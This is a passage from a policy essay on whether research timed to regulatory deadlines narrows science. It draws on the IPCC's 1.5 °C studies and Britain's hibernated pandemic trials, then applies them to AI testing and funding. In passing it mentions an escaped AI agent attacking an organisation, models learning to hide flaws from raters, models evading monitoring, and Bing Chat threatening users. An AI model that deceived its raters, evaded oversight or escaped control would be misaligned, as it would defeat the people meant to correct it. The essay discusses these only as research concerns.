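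More broadly, he worried that researchers and funders would bend their plans towards negotiators' short-term questions. He argued that climate research has other purposes, such as understanding how the Earth works, challenging accepted ideas about climate and society, and helping cities to plan. He warned scientists not to start new rounds of studies in the naive expectation that these would change politics.

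The IPCC did meet its deadline. HAPPI's many runs dealt with much of the noise in simulated weather, but not with the difficulty of predicting local economic and ecological damage. There is good evidence that the target redirected research, as Hulme feared. Soon after the Paris Agreement, Rogelj and Knutti's *Geosciences after Paris* called for an "accelerated effort" to investigate a 1.5 °C world. The research institute Climate Analytics (2016) expected the feasibility of the limit, and the effects of temporarily exceeding it, to become central to climate science.

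Livingston and Rummukainen (2020), in *Taking science by surprise*, interviewed IPCC report authors and studied documents on the report's origins. They argue that climate politics framed the IPCC's work and that the 1.5 °C target acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation. They call 1.5 °C a boundary object, a term in the study of science for something that different communities share but use in their own ways. They also say the IPCC helped to organise research, although its formal job is only to assess it. In an earlier thesis, *Climate Science for Policy?*, Livingston (2018) found that IPCC authors actively shape what governments know about climate change, partly by choosing which findings to present.

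This research explains how the target changed science but doesn't show that science suffered. To show that, someone would have to identify the projects that lost money or staff to 1.5 °C research and argue that those projects would have been more valuable.

Mitchell and colleagues replied to Hulme that a scientist's job is to inform, and that other people decide whether the information makes a difference. They also thought he had overlooked the danger of doing nothing. Without new experiments, the IPCC could describe the cost of reaching 1.5 °C but not the damage avoided, and its report would make the lower limit look worse than it was. The experiments would be cheap compared with the next large international round of climate modelling.

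Mitchell and several of his co-authors went on to run HAPPI, so they were arguing for their own project. Their case is still persuasive, because political assumptions had already shaped the research agenda before Paris. Scientists had neglected 1.5 °C because they thought governments would never attempt to meet that limit. The countries most exposed to climate change wanted this research, but they had less influence over research budgets than the countries that do most of the modelling.

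Hulme did not object in principle to answering governments' requests. He had earlier proposed splitting the IPCC into several bodies, including a policy analysis panel with its own interdisciplinary staff, which he thought would handle these requests better. The panel would be close to a standing rapid-response capacity, and it would leave other researchers freer to choose their own subjects.

### Studies approved before the outbreak

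British health researchers tried to create such capacity after the 2009 influenza pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, had funded studies soon after the outbreak began, but some finished too late to affect patient care much. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) attributes the delay to the time needed to invite proposals, choose among them, release the money and obtain ethical and regulatory approval. A team funded in 2008, before the outbreak, published results within weeks of the first British cases.

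In 2012 the NIHR therefore funded a set of studies for the next influenza pandemic. The researchers obtained permissions, arranged access to data and ran pilots where they could. They then put the studies into what they called hibernation, maintaining them just enough that they could start when a pandemic came.

Maintaining the dormant studies was harder than the name suggests. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close them because their systems had no category for research that was approved but not collecting data. Simpson and colleagues concluded that "in progress, but awaiting activation" would have been a better description. Changing technology also caused problems. One study relied on software that family doctors were gradually abandoning, another used paper forms while hospitals moved to electronic records, and a telephone survey had to allow for the growing number of homes without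 a landline.

Staff could also fall ill or return to treating patients during a pandemic. The team planning a steroid trial appointed deputies, including one for its chief investigator, and rehearsed the start of the trial. Other teams automated their analysis so that substitutes could run it. Some studies never went fully dormant. One collected data at 5 to 20 doctors' practices each winter to keep its procedures working, and the study of influenza in pregnancy used a reporting system that had also tracked exposure to the Zika virus.

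In 2018, about two years before COVID-19, the researchers received a request to adapt the influenza studies to other new infections.

### How the studies started in 2020

*The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers had activated eight of nine studies by spring 2020.

| Study | Purpose | Position in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
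| FluTEST | Survey what people know and do about an outbreak | First to start, without substantial changes |
| UKOSS | Follow infected women during and after pregnancy | Started, with COVID-19 in place of influenza |
| CCP-UK | Collect standard data and samples from hospital patients | More than 3,250 patients by 31 March |
| RTM | Forecast the course of an epidemic | Adapted to COVID-19; simulated scenarios for the government's advisers in February |
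| FLU-CATs | Help doctors decide whom to send to hospital | Adapted to include telephone consultations |
| PAINTED | Help emergency departments identify patients at high risk | Renamed PRIEST; extended to other respiratory infections and to ambulances |
| EAVE | Measure the effects of vaccines and drugs from linked health records | Extended to more people and data; awaiting permission for the changes |
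| ASAP | Test a steroid in hospital patients | Became one arm of a larger trial, RECOVERY |
| PIPS | Measure how widely the infection has spread | Not activated |

The total of eight includes two borderline cases. EAVE was still waiting for permission, and RTM was already in use for seasonal influenza before the pandemic. The 2019 account of the portfolio listed only eight studies, without CCP-UK, so seven of those eight went ahead.

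Advance approval saved the most time when researchers had to change their studies the least. The EAVE and PRIEST teams had broadened their studies enough to need a new review, though PRIEST's was expedited. CCP-UK had been written for emerging infections in general, so its team could enrol COVID-19 patients under the existing approval.

The PIPS researchers planned to add questions and blood samples to the Health Survey for England, an annual household survey. Simpson and colleagues had noted beforehand that this required the survey to continue during a pandemic, and PIPS failed when social distancing stopped the survey's fieldwork in 2020. Officials therefore lost a prepared way to estimate how many people had caught the virus, which they needed to work out how often it killed.

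RECOVERY produced the most important result. It enrolled its first patient within two weeks of 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In June its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. ASAP's designers had planned to test the same drug at the same daily dose. In 2021 the EAVE researchers reported that a first dose of vaccine greatly reduced hospital admissions in Scotland. They had designed the study to measure this kind of effect.

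### How much credit the dormant studies deserve

Simpson and colleagues, who were running the studies themselves, called the portfolio "an optimal way" to prepare for new infections. They wrote this in spring 2020, before most results were in, and had no comparison to show how fast British researchers would have moved without the portfolio.

A 2022 review, *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, gives most of the credit for RECOVERY to Britain's existing research networks. The trial's founders worked at publicly funded centres, and research staff were already in place throughout the National Health Service (NHS), so 176 hospital trusts could take part. The two explanations are compatible, since ASAP supplied a worked-out question about steroids and the trial needed the network to enrol patients fast enough to answer it.

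The government also made it easier to start COVID-19 research. On 16 March 2020 the health department told NIHR-funded staff to prioritise nationally sponsored studies of the disease, and the NIHR's research network stopped setting up most others. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* counts 95 national priority studies. Even if all eight activated studies were among them, they made up less than a tenth. Many teams evidently started quickly without years of preparation, though this held back research on other diseases.

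The portfolio covered only part of what officials needed to know. FluTEST could show whether people followed official advice but not whether the advice slowed the virus. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, found only weak evidence on measures other than drugs and vaccines. For 11 types of measure, including ventilation and testing people without symptoms, it found modelling but no trials or observational studies in British populations. The review recommends preparing "sleeper" studies of such measures, which researchers could start when the next outbreak begins.

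### How far the two cases apply to AI

The effects of half a degree of warming didn't change between 2016 and 2018, so HAPPI's results were still current when the IPCC reviewed them. AI models change quickly, and developers had released newer ones by the time Hong and colleagues published their biology trial. The climate case therefore doesn't show that an AI team could spend 28 months preparing for a known date and finish with a current finding.

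HAPPI's method of fixing the outcome and leaving the date open is more useful. AI researchers could fix a level of ability, such as being able to take over a well-defended network unaided, and study how much damage would follow and which defences would limit it. They could hire human experts to stand in for the future model. The results would still apply after the next model release because they would not depend on which model reached that level first.

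AI researchers would have a weaker basis for such a study than climate modellers do. The same physics governs a world half a degree warmer, and modellers can check their simulations against past weather. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of how a more capable AI system would behave. Human experts are an imperfect stand-in for such a system because, for example, they work more slowly than software and can't be copied a thousand times.

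The dormant studies are a closer match for AI incidents, which are also unpredictable in timing and may not take the expected form. Researchers had prepared for influenza, but they could keep most of their questions, forms and hospital sites when the pandemic turned out to be a coronavirus. Similarly, an AI team could get approval for a trial of whether models help novices with dangerous biology, and choose the model when the trial begins. The ethics committee would probably want to review the trial again if that model were far more capable than those it had considered, much as EAVE needed new permission for its changes.

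Eight years on standby would be too long for most AI tests, even with occasional repairs. The UK AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks became too easy for the best models while the institute was using them regularly. An AI test therefore needs something like FLU-CATs' winter runs, but held several times a year, with harder tasks added as models improve.

British researchers could also run their studies in a public health service, and the government could order staff to give those studies priority. But the institute depends on developers' consent. If it lost that consent during a crisis, it could not use a test that was otherwise ready, just as PIPS stopped when household visits were halted. Testers can reduce this risk by agreeing on emergency access beforehand and keeping a version of each test that runs on open-weight models.

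A dormant study also needs an agreed trigger. The World Health Organization declares pandemics, but no body has an equivalent role for AI. Funders could write the trigger into the grant, such as a confirmed attack by an escaped AI agent on an outside organisation. Researchers would then not have to spend the first weeks arguing over whether the event is serious enough.

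## Does working to a policy calendar narrow research?

Hulme feared that climate researchers would plan their work around whatever negotiators wanted to know next. AI researchers who prepare for regulatory dates face the same criticism. A test that is ready on the day a law takes effect may be useful, but the people who wrote it could have spent that time on a problem no law mentions.

### How dated questions could crowd out others

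One criticism is that working to a policy calendar draws funding away from research with no known user or deadline. Suppose a foundation receives two proposals. One team wants to build a cyberattack test for the AI Office, and it can name the officials who will use the test and the day they will need it. The other wants to work out how to tell whether an AI system reasons well about ethics. A funder who values information by the specific decisions it will inform will score the second proposal close to zero, because it has no user and no date.

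Funders respond to regulators' needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators get the tests they lack and to make testing institutions harder to dismantle. It also asked for tests of "the right risks, not just the obvious ones", so it was aware that research could become too narrow.

Officials tend to prefer questions whose importance they can easily see and whose answers they can understand and act on. A minister can see at once why it matters whether a model can take over a company's network. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an example from research on bias. Developers can easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about a group of people, and anyone can check the result. The same model may still show bias in the words and ideas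 it associates with different groups, which is much harder to detect. An official who saw only the results on hostile statements might think the developer had solved the problem.

Some important problems may never appear on a policy calendar. The computer scientist Wei Dai lists several in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that advanced AI could let large organisations coordinate so well that power becomes concentrated in a few of them. Another is that people may rely on AI systems that are poor at philosophy to do safety research. No parliament has scheduled a vote on either problem, and a researcher would struggle to say what a finished answer looks like.

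In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, Dai argues that work on legible problems, those that company leaders and policymakers understand, can do harm beyond leaving other problems neglected. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while problems they understand remain open. Once researchers solve those, the release goes ahead with the problems they don't understand still unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has a low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk.

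Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose that researchers need 6 years to solve the legible problems and 10 years to solve the obscure ones, and that leaders release the system as soon as the legible ones are out of the way. People then live with an unsafe system for

10 − 6 = 4 years.

If extra funding helps researchers solve the legible problems in 4 years, the dangerous period grows to 6 years. If researchers instead persuade leaders that the obscure problems are real, the leaders delay the release until year 10 and the dangerous period disappears. Dai therefore considers making an obscure problem legible almost as good as solving it.

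A regulatory date could give a company an official reason to call its model safe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers who follow the EU's code of practice are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. That presumption concerns legal duties, but a company's board could easily mistake it for a finding that the model is safe.

### Would leaders wait?

Dai's conclusion depends on leaders delaying a release until researchers have solved the problems that leaders can see. Several commenters on the post doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would release a system anyway, solving a legible problem beforehand just makes that system less dangerous. The argument therefore applies best to the most cautious companies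 and governments, whose decisions depend on what researchers have solved.

Dai also summarises a reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on an obscure one. For example, learning to align current models could give them the skills to align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Nobody can settle this in general, because it is rarely clear in advance which technique will help solve later problems.

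Another commenter worried less about timing than about side effects, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes the obscure ones worse. The commenter's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Raters might reward answers that look good, so the model learns to hide flaws.

### Missing will and lost credibility

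Some advocates think that preparing evidence for a date, on any subject, does not address the real shortage, which is of political will. In their view, specialists already know of many useful precautions that governments are unwilling to require. They cite screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make dangerous sequences harder to obtain. Specialists have recommended it for years, and the American government's AI action plan mentions it, but by mid-2026 it was still not compulsory.

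Some advocates say that many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. Neither a new study nor one half-hour meeting will do much to persuade someone who doesn't yet believe the risk is real. Officials tend to act after hearing the same thing from several people they trust, but researchers get credit for saying something new. The advocates would therefore shift money from research to advocacy. They would still fund research on open questions, such as whether AI systems can be sentient, and experiments that demonstrate a danger vividly.

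At least some of the people who argue for timing research to policy dates run organisations that would benefit from it. The argument also fits some cases better than others. In California, legislators dropped annual audits from SB 53 even though the state's expert report had recommended verifying developers' claims, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of political will rather than a lack of evidence. The European AI Office, by contrast, had enforcement powers in August 2026 but few finished tests.

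Researchers can also lose trust by emphasising a near-term danger. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that this happened after ChatGPT's release, when safety advocates used the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make AI risk concrete. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but the caveats were lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current models posed only a limited biological risk, the advocates lost credibility, and officials may now be slower to believe a better-founded warning.

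Leicht doesn't name any official who reacted this way, so the claim is hard to check. The evidence on biological risk has also kept changing since he wrote. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in February 2026 the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices. A confident claim that the danger was present, or that it was absent, would have been hard to defend throughout that period. It is safer to say which models a warning covers and how strong the evidence is, although that makes the warning less memorable.

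Leicht would have used the years after ChatGPT to build testing institutes rather than push for binding rules. Institutes face less opposition when they start and can gain expertise and a reputation before the risks become concrete. He concedes that this plan assumes the dangers will grow fairly smoothly, with warnings that leave time to act.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Policy dates narrow research more when officials will act only on strong evidence, because problems that are hard to measure may never meet that standard. Researchers disagree about how high the standard should be. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) argues that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" to address them. Bommasani, who published it with 16 co-authors, later led the writing of California's expert report.

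Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard favours some risks over others because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead people about rare disasters, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. And industries such as tobacco have repeatedly called for more research to delay regulation.

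Casper and colleagues base their solution on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

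They list 15 measures of this kind, among them registering models, reporting incidents, and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the measures fully and five in part, while Britain had adopted only one, its testing institute.

Casper and colleagues also found the 2024 article's milestones for researchers and policymakers too vague to be useful. One was a taxonomy of risks, which the AI Risk Repository had arguably provided already. They add that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which ones. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

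The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. The California report draws on the same histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, and the 15 measures include much of what the report recommends on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting. Both sides want governments to require information before knowing exactly how large each risk is. Some defenders of evidence-based policy also suggest agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response.

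Casper and colleagues differ more with the California report on thresholds. They defend using computing power to decide which developers a process rule covers, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. The California report warned against relying on computing power alone. The harder disagreement is over substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, where both waiting for proof and acting without it can do harm.

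Process rules can also narrow the evidence. A duty to report incidents reveals events that companies recognise as incidents, but it would reveal little about, for example, people gradually losing the habit of checking what AI systems tell them.

### Long-term problems in regulators' plans

The EU's categories suggest that officials look beyond immediate and simple problems. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, providers who follow the code of practice must assess the four risks it lists, including loss of control, and look for others that could arise from their model's capabilities. The Commission gave loss of control its own lot in the 2025 tender, and members of the scientific panel can start preparing an alert on a systemic risk without waiting for an assignment.

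Work for regulators can also expose questions that researchers have neglected. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks by the capabilities and risks in the EU's code. None of them tested the capabilities most central to loss of control. Researchers had mostly written these benchmarks to measure performance on well-defined tasks, without a regulator in mind, and had overlooked a long-term problem. Climate scientists had similarly overlooked 1.5 °C of warming before governments asked about it.

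The index by Emmerson and colleagues, published a year later, does cover loss of control, defined broadly enough to include deception, power-seeking and plain misalignment. The two projects sorted questions by different rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much new testing appeared in between.

Naming a problem in a code or tender doesn't guarantee that anyone will study the hardest part of it. Contractors will probably test what they can score, such as whether a model evades monitoring. It is much harder to test whether a system's aims would remain acceptable as it gained power, and that question is closer to Dai's concern.

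Institutions with a standing capacity can fund research that has no regulatory deadline because their budgets don't depend on one date. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project made its first grants in early 2026, averaging £450,000 each, for work in eight countries. The £27 million total is substantial for research of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support the project alongside Canada's institute, and the developers that help to pay for the research may influence which problems it covers.

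*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes almost the opposite complaint. During the negotiations over the EU's code, participants disagreed about whether to focus on extreme risks or give other kinds equal weight. The final list of four risks is mostly traditional AI safety concerns and hardly mentions fundamental rights. Researchers who study how general-purpose models discriminate may therefore find it harder to interest the AI Office than those who study loss of control. The Act deals with discrimination mainly through its high-risk rules, which legislators have just postponed.

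### What papers and grants show

Policy documents have narrowed over time. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) used software to group EU documents from 2018 to 2025 by topic. The early documents dealt mostly with ethical principles, and the later ones with enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance. Some of this narrowing was unavoidable, because once a law passes, officials have to explain how to comply with it. The change in policy documents alone doesn't show whether researchers followed it.

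*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black people, has the best data on research topics. Silva and a co-author analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to identify papers mainly about AI safety or AI ethics from their titles and abstracts. In a second pass, the model removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, then assigned each remaining paper one main topic.

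To check the labels, the researchers ran samples through a second model. Its labels matched 98% of the initial sorting decisions and 85% of the decisions about which papers to keep, though much of that 85% could be due to chance. One of the researchers then judged the cases where the models' labels differed and sided with the original label in 73% of them.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the same period, the amount of conceptual work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, stayed roughly the same, with about 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other safety research grew.

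Most of the growth was in topics outside regulators' categories. Three topics account for 72% of all the safety papers: interpretability (the study of how models work internally), red-teaming and alignment training methods. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming or AI control (keeping models safe even if they try to misbehave). The true share is probably higher, because a paper on extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot could count as red-teaming, and testing institutes often publish reports instead of conference papers.

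Silva found a much clearer narrowing in methods. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. Regulators probably didn't cause this, since the AI Office's tender pays for studies with human participants. The more likely reason is that automated tests are cheaper and faster.

Safety papers also rarely mention harm to people or social groups (11%, compared with 78% of ethics papers). Eight mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the study counts most work on social bias as ethics. But of all 254 papers focused on race, regardless of label, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Ethics kept a 5% to 7% share of the conferences throughout, so safety's growth did not push it out.

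Grants show a stronger shift towards testing. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, compiles 323 events in the field's history, including individually recorded grants totalling $763.6 million. It lists no such grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million since.

| Source of evaluation grants | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 |
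| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 |
| European AI Office | 9.8 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers | 9.2 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 |

Government bodies supplied $76 million of this, or 79%. The European figure appears to be the €9 million tender. But the total depends on how each institute is classified. The table counts all recorded money from Canada's institute as evaluation spending, although the institute also supports the Alignment Project. The post counts funding for Britain's original AI taskforce as field-building, although the taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which is best known for its tests.

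The post also reports that philosophical foundations and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The 67% is six of only nine events. The later period has far more events, partly because recent records were easier to find.

### Other explanations for the shift

The timing suggests regulators did not start the move away from conceptual work. Events in agent foundations became rare after 2021, two years before Britain set up the first government safety institute. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes the decline to donors, who lost interest in abstract theories of agents once large neural networks looked like the most likely route to advanced AI. Interpretability, by contrast, has grown with no regulatory date and only about $1 million in recorded grants. The number of papers found by a keyword search rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

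Companies also influence what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that AI companies' own safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with little on risks after release. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer work that improves a product before it goes on sale. The developers' AI Safety Fund has supported projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are three of the four risks in the EU's code. Growth in research on those subjects therefore wouldn't by itself show that regulators caused it.

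The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules allows a better test, because it moved one set of dates and left another in place. If the calendar steers research, then after November 2025 researchers should have proposed fewer projects on high-risk systems, compared with projects on general-purpose models. Let *H* be the number of grant applications on high-risk systems and *G* the number on general-purpose models, before (1) and after (2) the Commission proposed the delay. The estimated effect is

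(*H*₂ − *H*₁) − (*G*₂ − *G*₁).

With invented figures, if *H* fell from 40 to 30 while *G* rose from 50 to 55, the estimate would be −10 − 5 = −15, or 15 fewer applications than one would otherwise expect. Applications are a better measure here than published papers, which reflect choices researchers made a year or more earlier.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would distort the result, because it probably drew researchers to general-purpose models regardless of the policy calendar. To avoid this, analysts could stop counting in June 2026. They could also compare European applicants with those in countries where no such rule was rescheduled. They would need several funders to share records of both rejected and successful applications, since a funder's preference for questions tied to regulatory dates would otherwise look like a change in what researchers wanted to study.
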